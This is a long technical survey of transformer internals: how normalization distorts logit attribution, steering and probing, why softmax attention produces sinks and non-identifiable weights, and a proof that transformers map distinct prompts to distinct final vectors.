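Each normalization multiplies every term that passes through it by the same number. Elhage and colleagues note in their 2021 framework that this number differs between layers, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of terms that pass through different layers.

Direct logit attribution holds the final divisor fixed, so a component's contribution is not the amount the logit would fall if that component were removed, even if every other component's output stayed the same. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the final stream was (7, 1), the divisor was 5 and the logit was 3.0. Removing the head's output leaves (3, 4), whose root mean square is only 3.54, so the logit falls to 10/3.54 = 2.83.

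| Component removed | Contribution with the scale frozen | Fall in the logit with the scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Head (4, −3) | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| MLP (2, 2) | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 1.12 |

The head even drops from second place to last. Comparing two logits instead of one doesn't help, because the divisor applies to both.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen-scale attribution of every attention head in GPT-2 Small with the recomputed effect of removing that head, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the two differed by 49% of the effect's typical size (confidence interval 30% to 66%). Frozen-scale attribution is therefore a poor estimate of what removing a head would do, though it is a sound way to divide up a logit.

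### Steering vectors act through the angle

A steering vector adds $\alpha v$ to the stream, and the next layer receives only the direction of the sum. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the stream. With $\alpha=10$, a stream of length 10 turns by 45 degrees, while a stream of length 100 turns by less than 6. Stream length can differ between layers, so a coefficient that is overwhelming at one layer can be negligible at another.

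Recent papers correct for this in different ways. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports strength as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the added vector's length to a chosen fraction of each token's stream length, which also corrects for differences between tokens.

Other steering methods rotate the stream by a set amount and keep its length fixed. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this constraint on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. After a strong rotation, making the stream 20% longer lowered perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the steered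 behavior by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a vector of fixed length has limited room, so a strong concept crowds out other information. In the equations, lengthening the stream doesn't change what the next layer reads, so the benefit must come from the stream's size relative to what later layers add. In their strongest setting, a stream that started perpendicular to the concept keeps only 71% of its original component after the rotation. Lengthening the rotated stream by 20% raises this to 86%, so later updates disturb that component less.

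### Probes on raw and normalized states

A probe trained on the raw stream can use the stream's length, which normalization removes before the next layer. For example, a probe that fires when the first coordinate exceeds 5 separates (3, 0, −3) from (30, 0, −30), which are identical after normalization. A monitor with such a threshold could also give different results on a new version of the model whose streams were longer, even if their directions stayed the same.

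How much this matters depends on the property and the layer. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, compared the two kinds of input using structural probes. These probes apply a linear map to the stream and are trained so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. A probe's matrix can absorb LayerNorm's mean subtraction and gain, and the shift cancels when the probe subtracts one word's vector from another's. The probe can't account for only one step, the division by each token's $\sigma$.

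In GPT-2, the best probes recovered 77.55% of the links in the trees from raw states and 77.41% from normalized states. Across layers, probes on normalized states scored 0.5 points lower on average. The gap exceeded 1.5 points only at the deepest layers, where the residual stream's norm grows sharply.

Aparin and Gaintseva found the same for their concepts. Probes on raw and normalized states were almost equally accurate, and probes given only a state's length stayed near chance. These results cover only a few simple concepts and grammatical structure, so the length could still reveal other properties.

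### Keys that attention cannot select

Normalization also affects which positions an attention head can pick out. The score of a position is a dot product, so a key halfway between two others gets the average of their scores and can't score higher than both. Brody and colleagues prove more generally that no query can give the highest score to a key in the interior of the convex hull (the smallest convex shape) of the other keys.

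Among the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the third lies halfway between the other two, so no query can score it higher than both. After rescaling to equal length, the keys become (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1, 1), and the query (1, 1) scores them 1.41, 1.41 and 2. In general, when distinct keys lie on a sphere or an ellipsoid, none is inside the convex hull of the others, so for each key some query scores it highest.

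Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with a residual stream of only eight coordinates. Without rescaling, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer were unselectable, and with rescaling none were. They expect the benefit to shrink in wider models, where a key is less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the others.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because "key" here means the normalized input, with $W_K$ moved into the query. In a large model, $W_K$ projects that input down to 64 or 128 dimensions. After this projection, a point from the sphere can land inside the convex hull of the others, so a particular head may still be unable to select some positions.

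LayerNorm's mean subtraction has a more modest benefit. It makes all normalized inputs perpendicular to the all-ones direction, so a query along that direction attends to every position equally. A small model without mean subtraction still learned to find the most common token, but it needed three times as many training steps.

### Streams grow with depth in most trained models

In most trained transformers, the residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer. Researchers found in 2023 that its length in GPT-2 XL grew by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, or roughly fivefold over 36 layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers analyzed.

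Normalization may explain why layers write new information at a larger scale instead of erasing old components. To erase a component, a layer would have to write its exact negative, but normalization prevents the layer from reading the component's true size. Writing at a larger scale is easier and makes the old component relatively small.

Growth in the residual stream's norm is a learned regularity, not a generic property of the architecture, because adding to the stream can also shrink it. For example, a head that attends to the current token and writes back a small negative multiple of what it reads will shorten the stream, even if its weights change slightly. In some of EleutherAI's models, the stream does shrink over part of the depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues instead that growth follows from the additive stream itself and leaves deep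 layers with too little influence.

Growth in the stream's length may also be useful to the model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that in 16 language models, about 99% of the coordinates of the normalization gain follow a shared trajectory across layers, and interprets the growth as a learned code for depth. If that is right, forcing the stream to a constant length would remove information the model uses.

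### Removing normalization from trained models

Baroni and colleagues tested how much trained models depend on normalization. They replaced $\sigma$, which differs for every token, with a fixed average, turning LayerNorm into a linear map plus a constant. Replacing every $\sigma$ at once ruined the model, so they replaced one normalization at a time and fine-tuned in between. They also added a penalty that kept $\sigma$ similar across positions. The control models had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

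| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These losses were measured on web text like the fine-tuning data, so they can miss severe failures on rare inputs. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the average loss of the altered GPT-2 XL jumped to 130 because the model was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Filtering out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data brought the loss down to 2.40, against 2.38 for the control.

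Without the per-token divisor, frozen-scale attribution matches the recomputed effect exactly, because there is no scale left to freeze. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate activation patching with less compute. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not reduce the errors in this approximation, so other nonlinear steps must cause most of the error, rather than LayerNorm as researchers had believed.

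The altered models also differ internally from the originals, so they are imperfect stand-ins. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream vector at the first token normally reaches a length of about 3,600, but in the altered version it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The "confidence neurons" in the last MLP also stopped working. These neurons affect all logits about equally and adjust the model's confidence by changing the divisor in the final normalization.

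*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) shows that the final normalization has a separate role. It discards the length of the last stream vector $h$, so lengthening $h$ cannot change the loss $\ell$, and $\nabla_h\ell\cdot h=0$. Without this normalization, doubling $h$ doubles every logit. If the correct token has a logit of 2 and the only other token has a logit of 1, doubling both raises the correct token's probability from 73% to 88%, so training keeps pushing the logits up.

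They therefore removed the internal normalizations gradually and kept the final one. GPT-2 XL then had a loss of 2.51 on web text and 2.53 on the Pile. When they also removed the final one, using a penalty to keep the stream's length near a target, the losses were 2.53 and 2.65. So the failure on rare sequences came from how Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, not from its absence alone.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies the same idea. It removes all 25 normalizations from a model of GPT-2's size so that a solver can check explanations of the model's circuits. This raises the loss by 0.009. The model also replaces softmax with a function that can give attention weights of exactly zero.

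None of these experiments used a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues also caution that they did not test the extreme activations found in large modern models, and a fixed divisor seems most likely to fail on those activations.

### Transformers trained without normalization

Some models never have a normalization step. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace it with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which squashes each coordinate separately:

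$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(ax)+\beta$$

Here $a$ is a single learned number for the whole layer. Llama models using this layer were trained with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens each. Their final losses were within 0.01 of those of the RMSNorm versions, and their average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were the same.

With $a=0.5$ and no gain or shift, DyT maps (3, 0, −3) to (0.91, 0, −0.91) and (30, 0, −30) to (1.00, 0, −1.00). A layer's input now depends on the length of the stream. Several statements that were identities for LayerNorm and RMSNorm lapse, and they lapse differently in DyT models and in models with a fixed divisor:

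| Statement | LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Fixed divisor | DyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer's input is independent of the stream's length | Yes | No | No |
| A layer's inputs lie on an ellipsoid | Yes | No | No, they lie inside a box |
| A logit splits exactly into contributions | If one number is frozen | Yes, with nothing frozen | If one number per coordinate is frozen |
| A rotated stream can give the same model | Yes | Yes | No |

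DyT, in the last row, applies tanh to each coordinate separately, which gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Ordinary transformers have one only inside the MLP. With a fixed divisor, by contrast, even the angle between two feature directions depends on the choice of basis, as it does in a model with no normalization.

DyT makes some analyses easier because changing one coordinate of the stream changes only that coordinate of the layer's input, whereas with LayerNorm it changes all of them. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses DyT because this property makes the derivatives of an MLP block practical to compute.

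It is less clear how well such functions replace normalization in language models. When Qiu and colleagues switched to a coordinate-wise function, the loss rose far more than it did for Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues tuned the starting value of $a$ for each model size, which might explain part of the difference. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) presents a later replacement that outperforms both LayerNorm and DyT, but the reported gains are for images, speech and DNA.

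## Softmax attention: limits on mixing, attention sinks and the reading of attention weights

Attention heads are the only components of a standard transformer that move information between positions. Softmax limits how they can do this, whatever parameters the model learns. In some tasks, it also forces a head to put nearly all of its attention on one uninformative token. Heads in most trained models often do this. Attention weights are hard to interpret because, in a long text, many different sets of attention weights can give the same output.

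### What softmax fixes for any weights

Let $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ be the score of position $j$ for the query at position $i$. Let $v_j=\hat x_jW_VW_O$ be the *value vector* at $j$, which is what the head would add to the stream if it attended only to $j$. The head's output $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ is a weighted average, since the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. From the value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), a head can produce (1, 1) or (1.5, 0.5), but never (2, 2) or (0, 0). A head that ignores word order also can't count, because repeating the whole text leaves the average unchanged.

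No weight is exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic every visible token contributes something. (On real hardware, very small weights round to zero.)

Adding the same constant to all of a position's scores multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the attention weights don't change. The scores (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raw scores therefore can't be compared between positions. Lee removes the constant by subtracting each position's average score from its scores, so that they sum to zero. In one head of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the centered score averaged 6.1 for the first token and 1.5 for a token attending to itself. A score that is 4.6 higher gives about 100 times the weight.

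The rank of the score matrix is also limited. For $n$ tokens, the scores form an $n\times n$ matrix $QK^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$, whose rank is at most $d_h$ because $Q$ and $K$ have only $d_h$ columns. In a head of width 64, the million scores for a 1,000-token text depend on only 128,000 numbers. Rotary position encoding doesn't change this, because it rotates each query and key separately before the dot product. The bound applies to the scores before masking and softmax, and the exponential in softmax can raise the rank.

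All of these are identities. Lee also found that trained models stay far below the rank bound, which doesn't follow from the algebra. Twenty directions captured 98% of the variance in the centered scores at 256 tokens and 96% at 512 to 1,024 tokens.

### Attention spreads out over long texts

Suppose the highest and lowest scores at a position differ by $D$. Every other token then has at least $e^{-D}$ times the weight of the top token, so with $n$ tokens

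$$a_{max}\le\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-D}}=\frac{e^D}{e^D+n-1}$$

With a gap of $D=10$, the top token can receive at most 0.96 of the attention among 1,000 tokens and at most 0.02 among a million. For one token to receive half the attention among $n$ tokens, the gap must be at least $\ln(n-1)$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million.

The gap between attention scores can't grow without limit once training has fixed the weights. RMSNorm gives every input a length of $\sqrt d$ (with the gain folded into the matrices), so no score can exceed $\sigma_Q\sigma_K\,d/\sqrt{d_h}$ in size, where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which $W_Q$ and $W_K$ stretch any vector. Veličković et al. (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the finite vocabulary in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. For any fixed model of the kind they study and any given share of a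 head's attention, there is a text length beyond which no token can receive more than that share. This limit doesn't apply to heads that only see a window of recent tokens, or to heads whose position scheme subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with distance.

How soon the limit matters depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap in every head:

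| Model | Average gap | Highest possible weight at 4,000 tokens | Largest gap | Highest possible weight at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.69 | 0.07 | 14.78 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.82 | 0.08 | 32.74 | Almost 1 |

A head with the average gap can't focus on one token even in this file, but the head with the largest gap could do so in any text people are likely to give it.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It attended almost entirely to the correct item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size. Sharpening the softmax after training is a risky fix, because on large sets the wrong item may have the highest score.

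This bound affects claims about circuits, because a head that copies from exactly one token in short prompts may not do so in a much longer prompt. The bound applies only to single tokens, however. If a fixed fraction of the text is relevant, the total attention on that part need not fall.

### When softmax forces an attention sink

In many heads, most of the attention goes to the first token whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports such attention sinks in language, vision and multimodal models. The architecture doesn't guarantee sinks for all weights, or even for almost all weights, because setting $W_Q$ to zero makes attention uniform, and small changes to the weights keep it nearly uniform.

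Attention sinks are usually explained by the fact that a head with nothing to add must still put its attention somewhere, so it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds little to the output. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) gives a lower bound on this attention. Suppose the first value vector has length at most $\varepsilon$, and the weighted average of the others has length at least $m$. If the head's output is shorter than $\delta$, the first token must receive at least $1-(\delta+\varepsilon)/m$ of the attention. With $\delta=\varepsilon=0.01$ and $m=0.5$, that is 0.96. But if the other value vectors nearly cancel, $m$ is small and the bound is weak.

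Ran-Milo does not need to assume anything about cancellation, because the trigger task described earlier (output an average at the trigger and zero elsewhere) rules cancellation out. Each token is a vector with three coordinates that mark it as the first token, the trigger or an ordinary token. All tokens except the first also have random content in the remaining coordinates. The average covers every token from the second through the trigger. A model's error is the largest mistake it makes on any possible input.

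For a model with a single attention layer, the theorem covers every non-trigger position. Once the error is small enough, the first token receives nearly all of the attention there, on nearly all inputs. The proof supposes otherwise and derives a contradiction:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, and the target there is zero. Its value vector must therefore be close to zero.
2. Suppose an ordinary token $z$ receives weight of at least $\gamma$ at a position where the target is zero. Adding tokens to a text can only lower an existing weight, so $z$ would receive at least as much in a text of two or three tokens, where the proof can exclude cancellation. If the error is $\eta$, the value vector of $z$ then has length at most $4\eta/\gamma$. With an error of 0.001 and a weight of 0.1, that is 0.04.
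3. If this happens on more than a negligible share of inputs, there are two such tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ by a fixed amount in one content coordinate and nowhere else.
4. Place each of them in turn between the first token and the same trigger $t$. The correct outputs are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$. But the value vectors of $z$ and $z'$ are almost zero, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of the trigger's value vector. The proof chooses the coordinate so that the two targets can't both lie near that line.

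So the head can't avoid a sink by making all the value vectors small, because it needs them when the trigger appears.

The theorem for deeper models is much weaker. It covers stacks of attention layers with no residual connections, MLPs or normalization, and guarantees only that, on most inputs where the trigger isn't the second token, some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. The required accuracy also rises quickly with depth. If the second token's attention to the first is at most 90% in each of four layers, its attention to itself is at least 10% in each, but the proof multiplies these lower bounds, which gives only 0.0001. The proof then reaches a contradiction only if the model's error is far smaller than that.

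Ran-Milo's model without a sink has one layer and replaces softmax with $\text{ReLU}(s_{ij})$ divided by the number of tokens so far, not counting the first. The weights $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make the score 1 when the query comes from the trigger and the key from any token except the first, and 0 otherwise. The trigger position therefore outputs the average over all tokens so far except the first, and every other position outputs exactly zero.

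The proof for softmax extends to any rule under which the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and adding tokens never raises an existing weight. It does not cover the modified softmax of Kaul and colleagues, which adds 1 to the denominator, because those weights can all be close to zero.

In Ran-Milo's experiments with 16-token texts, single-layer softmax models put nearly all attention on the first token at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models put almost none there and were about as accurate. Deeper models, which had residual connections, showed the same contrast. But in a four-layer model with four heads per layer, one head gave the first token almost no attention, while other heads had strong sinks. So the theorem doesn't support the claim that every softmax head has a sink, even in a model that performs this task.

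The result applies to a language model only if its heads do something like the trigger task. Ran-Milo cites two heads that seem to. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B is active on code but not on ordinary prose.

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object to a strong assumption in Ran-Milo's proof, that any pair of tokens that can appear late in a text can also appear at positions 2 and 3. They prove a more general version that allows for position embeddings. Under conditions that they checked in trained language models, a head outputs zero for some tokens if and only if those tokens attend only to the first token.

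They also point out that if each token attends only to itself, the head moves no information between tokens, but its output isn't zero, so it still changes the residual stream. Súkeník and colleagues find this diagonal pattern in trained models too. They show that a sink usually requires smaller weights, which training favors, and this may explain why sinks are more common. A head therefore needs a sink to output zero, but not merely to avoid mixing tokens.

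### Gated attention

Giving a head another way to output zero should make the sink unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with mixture-of-experts models of 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. They kept softmax but multiplied each head's average, before $W_O$, by a gate:

$$y_i'=y_i\odot\text{sigmoid}(\hat x_iW_\theta)$$

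The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a gate near zero switches the head off at that position. They compared this design with several weaker gates:

| Gate | Share of attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One number per coordinate of each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
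| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappeared only when the gate could switch off individual heads for individual queries. A gate on the values can't do this, because it depends on the token that the head reads from and is therefore the same for every query. The sink barely shrank with a gate that never drops below 0.5, which can't switch a head off. This is good evidence that sinks in these models mostly serve to turn heads off, and that a large language model can work at least as well without them.

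Gating also makes attention maps harder to interpret, because the weights in a gated head still sum to one and the map looks normal even when the gate is closed and the head contributes nothing. Anyone reading the map has to multiply it by the gate.

Removing the constraint on the weights themselves has been less successful. Softpick, a rectified form of softmax, needs no sink, but *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) reports that it nearly matches ordinary softmax only in small models and falls behind in larger ones.

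### One pattern with two functions

A sink can also carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that switch a head off from sinks that *broadcast*, adding the same substantial vector to many positions. Both appear as a bright vertical stripe in the attention map, so distinguishing them requires looking at the value vectors. When nearly all of a head's attention goes to one token, its output can be close to zero only if that token's value vector is also close to zero.

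DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, had both kinds of sink. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. A second group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length. Interventions confirmed the difference. Setting the value vector to zero had little effect for sinks of the first kind, but giving them an ordinary value vector disrupted the model. For the second kind, the broadcasting sinks, setting the value vector to zero was the harmful intervention.

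Fesser and colleagues also found that gating eliminated the first kind of sink in vision transformers but made broadcasting more common. A model that puts little attention on the first token, as the gated language models do, may therefore still use some kind of sink.

### Different matrices for the same head

Many different matrices give exactly the same head. For any invertible $d_h\times d_h$ matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ with $W_QM$ and $W_K$ with $W_KM^{-\top}$. The scores stay the same because $M$ and its inverse cancel:

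$$(q_iM)(k_jM^{-\top})^\top=q_iMM^{-1}k_j^\top=q_ik_j^\top$$

Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $W_VN$ and $W_O$ with $N^{-1}W_O$ leaves their product unchanged for any invertible $N$. These changes affect only weights within the head, whereas rotating the whole residual stream requires compensating changes to the weights of every layer.

Rotary position encoding reduces the freedom in the queries and keys but not in $W_V$ and $W_O$. It groups query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair at its own rate. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), $M$ can then only rotate and rescale each pair.

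*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes a converse for attention without rotary encoding. Outside a negligible set of weights, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only by such changes and by the order of their heads. For almost all weights, the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ characterize each head, as *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) puts it. This supports the advice to study the products instead of the separate matrices.

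Measurements inside an attention head, such as the length of a key, can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, the keys (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally long, and the query (3, 2) gives them scores of 11 and 9 before scaling. Tripling the first coordinate of each key and dividing the query's first coordinate by three changes the keys to (9, 1) and (3, 3) and the query to (1, 2). The scores are still 11 and 9, but the first key is now more than twice as long as the second.

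Such choices can change practical results. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, a way to save memory, can remove different tokens in two models that compute the same function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) similarly shows that rescaling $W_Q$ against $W_K$ can change the ranking of heads by gradient size.

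The same caution applies to Lee's finding that the keys in a head have similar lengths. Lee computes

$$\mu_K=n\,\frac{\max_j\|k_j\|^2}{\sum_j\|k_j\|^2}$$

which is 1 when all keys have the same length and $n$ when one key has all of it. Across 5,888 heads in 16 models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the average was 1.5. A head in OPT-350m reached 26, and no head outside that model exceeded 8.6. Models with random weights also gave about 1.5. Normalization makes the inputs similar in length, and a random $W_K$ favors no position.

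This regularity describes the keys in the coordinates that initialization and training happened to use, not what the heads compute. In the example above, $\mu_K$ rises from 1 to 1.64 while the scores stay the same.

### Different attention weights with the same output

The changes of matrix described above don't affect the attention weights, but it may be impossible to recover the weights from the head's output. Suppose a head of width 1 reads three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 1, although a reader might infer from the first set that all three tokens matter equally and from the second that one dominates.

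Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, in long texts, more than one set of attention weights always gives the same head output. The $n$ value vectors of a head span at most $d_h$ dimensions. Keeping both their weighted sum and the total weight fixed therefore imposes at most $d_h+1$ linear conditions on the $n$ attention weights. When $n>d_h+1$, some nonzero change to the weights satisfies them all. Softmax weights are never zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive and valid. For a head of width 64 reading 1,000 tokens, at least 935 independent changes leave the output the same. This holds for any model parameters, so it is an identity.

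Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention pattern that can't affect the output, and call the remainder *effective attention*. In BERT, an older model whose heads have width 64, raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. The raw weights in the middle layers peaked on the token that separates sentences, but effective attention didn't have this peak. Effective attention can include negative numbers, so its weights are no longer shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction, under which the weights remain shares.

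*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) replies that the proof ignores how the head produces its weights. With the keys fixed, only the $d_h$ numbers in a query can vary, so the head could never produce most of the alternative patterns.

The alternatives also give different outputs when the input changes. If the middle value in the example rises from 1 to 2, the uniform weights give 1.33 and the concentrated weights give 1.8. An attention weight is exactly the rate at which the head's output changes with that position's value vector. The weights therefore have a meaning, but a researcher has to change a value vector to see it and can't read it from the output of a single run.

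### Matching brackets without readable attention

A researcher who has a model's exact weights may still be unable to tell what algorithm it uses. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied Dyck languages, which consist of properly nested brackets of several types. A program would normally predict the next closing bracket by keeping a stack of open brackets and looking at the most recent unmatched one. An attention head working this way would attend to that bracket.

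Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can predict brackets optimally without its attention map showing which brackets match. Inserting a matched pair such as "[ ]" never changes which bracket must close next, so the pair's two contributions in the second layer should cancel. Under some simplifying assumptions, this cancellation is necessary for optimal prediction at every length, and a model that meets the condition can predict optimally with suitable weights. Uniform attention can meet it if each closing bracket's value vector is the negative of its opening partner's. Matched pairs then drop out of the average and only the unmatched brackets remain, so all the relevant structure is in the value vectors and none is in the attention map.

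Trained models also vary in this way. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. They compared the models' attention patterns on the same text by summing the squared differences between weights. The average difference was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, close to the 2.85 between random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so most of the variation came from how the models divided the computation between the two layers.

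The study used tiny models and an artificial language, and a large difference between two patterns doesn't mean that either is random. The models were also less accurate on much longer texts, so they hadn't fully learned the rule. But the study refutes the assumption that a model that solves a structured task must show that structure in its attention weights.

### What causal tests and combined matrices add

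Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict work that traces whole circuits rather than inspecting one component at a time. Two practices partly avoid these problems. Studying $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ removes the head's arbitrary internal coordinates, and the second product also shows which inputs the head would shrink to almost nothing. Changing a value vector or blocking attention to a position, as Fesser and colleagues did, shows whether a large attention weight affects the rest of the model.

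The combined matrices still describe only one head. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers computing different functions can share any chosen weight matrix, although they construct these transformers by pruning a large random network, which doesn't resemble ordinary training. Brunner and colleagues note that after the first layer each position mixes information from several words, so an attention weight of 0.8 on a position isn't a weight of 0.8 on the word there.

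Causal tests need a sensible baseline, because a head may attend strongly to a token only because it usually does so for that pair of tokens. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average each head's attention between every pair of token types over a large body of text, then measure how far the head departs from that average in a given prompt. Early in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they could replace every head's attention with its average without changing the loss, but later in training the replacement did harm. Many of the heads that departed most from their averages were ones that earlier studies had linked to learning from examples in the prompt. For experiments that transfer a task from one prompt to another, picking heads this way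 worked about as well as picking them by causal tests and took only one run of the model.

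## Whether a transformer loses information about its input

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for almost all weight settings, a transformer gives different prompts different vectors at the last position, so that vector determines the prompt exactly. This is true even though some steps inside the transformer can turn different vectors into the same one. Normalization discards the length of the residual stream, and an attention head averages many value vectors into one. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and their vectors are scattered points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a step that merges some vectors in that space need not merge any two of those points.

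The theorem changes what a probe can show, because a vector that determines the whole prompt also determines every property of the prompt, whether or not the model uses that property.

### How the proof works

Take two prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r_\theta(s)$ be the last-position vector that a model with weights $\theta$ produces for $s$. The prompts collide when

$$h(\theta)=\|r_\theta(s)-r_\theta(s')\|^2=0$$

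1. The function $h$ is *real-analytic*, meaning that around every point it equals a convergent power series in the weights. Matrix multiplication, softmax, LayerNorm and smooth MLP curves such as GELU all have this property, and combining them preserves it.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, $\theta_1-\theta_2$ is zero on a line in the plane, and a line has no area.
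3. A single weight setting with $h>0$ therefore rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, set all the attention and MLP weights to zero. The final vector is then the token's embedding plus its position vector, and these can be chosen to differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, let one head attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy a value that depends on the token there.
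4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have measure zero. Random weights from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one.
5. Training could still move the weights onto an exception. With a single weight and the loss $\theta^2/2$, a gradient step of size 1 sends every starting value to 0. A step of size $\eta$ can flatten a whole region like this only if the determinant of $I-\eta\nabla^2\ell$ is zero throughout the region. This determinant is real-analytic too, so one nonzero value is enough. When all weights are zero, it equals $(1-\eta^2\|w\|^2)^d$, where $w$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over tokens and the target distribution. That is positive for any step size between 0 and 1.

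After any finite number of such steps, the weights still follow a continuous distribution and still avoid the exceptions.

### Which models the proof covers

Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use a real-analytic curve in the MLP. Other common design and training choices need separate checks:

| Choice | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
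| ReLU | No | It is zero for every negative input without being zero everywhere, so step 2 fails |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | No | The choice of experts switches abruptly |
| Tied embedding and unembedding matrices | Yes, with a small change | Step 3 doesn't use the unembedding, and the determinant in step 5 stays the same |
| Weight decay (shrinking all weights slightly at each step) | Yes, with a small change | The determinant in step 5 stays nonzero at ordinary settings |
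| Normalization gains that start at exactly 1 and biases at exactly 0 | Only before training | Step 5 needs every parameter to start from a continuous distribution |
| Gradient clipping and low-precision updates | No | They can flatten a region of weights |

The proof also assumes a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Models with rotary encoding have an exception, whatever their weights. If a prompt repeats one token, all its value vectors are equal, so attention's weighted average of them is that same vector. Every position then has the same stream after every layer, so "a", "a a" and "a a a" all end in the same vector. Putting a special start token before every prompt removes this exception, because the start token's share of the attention generally changes with the prompt's length.

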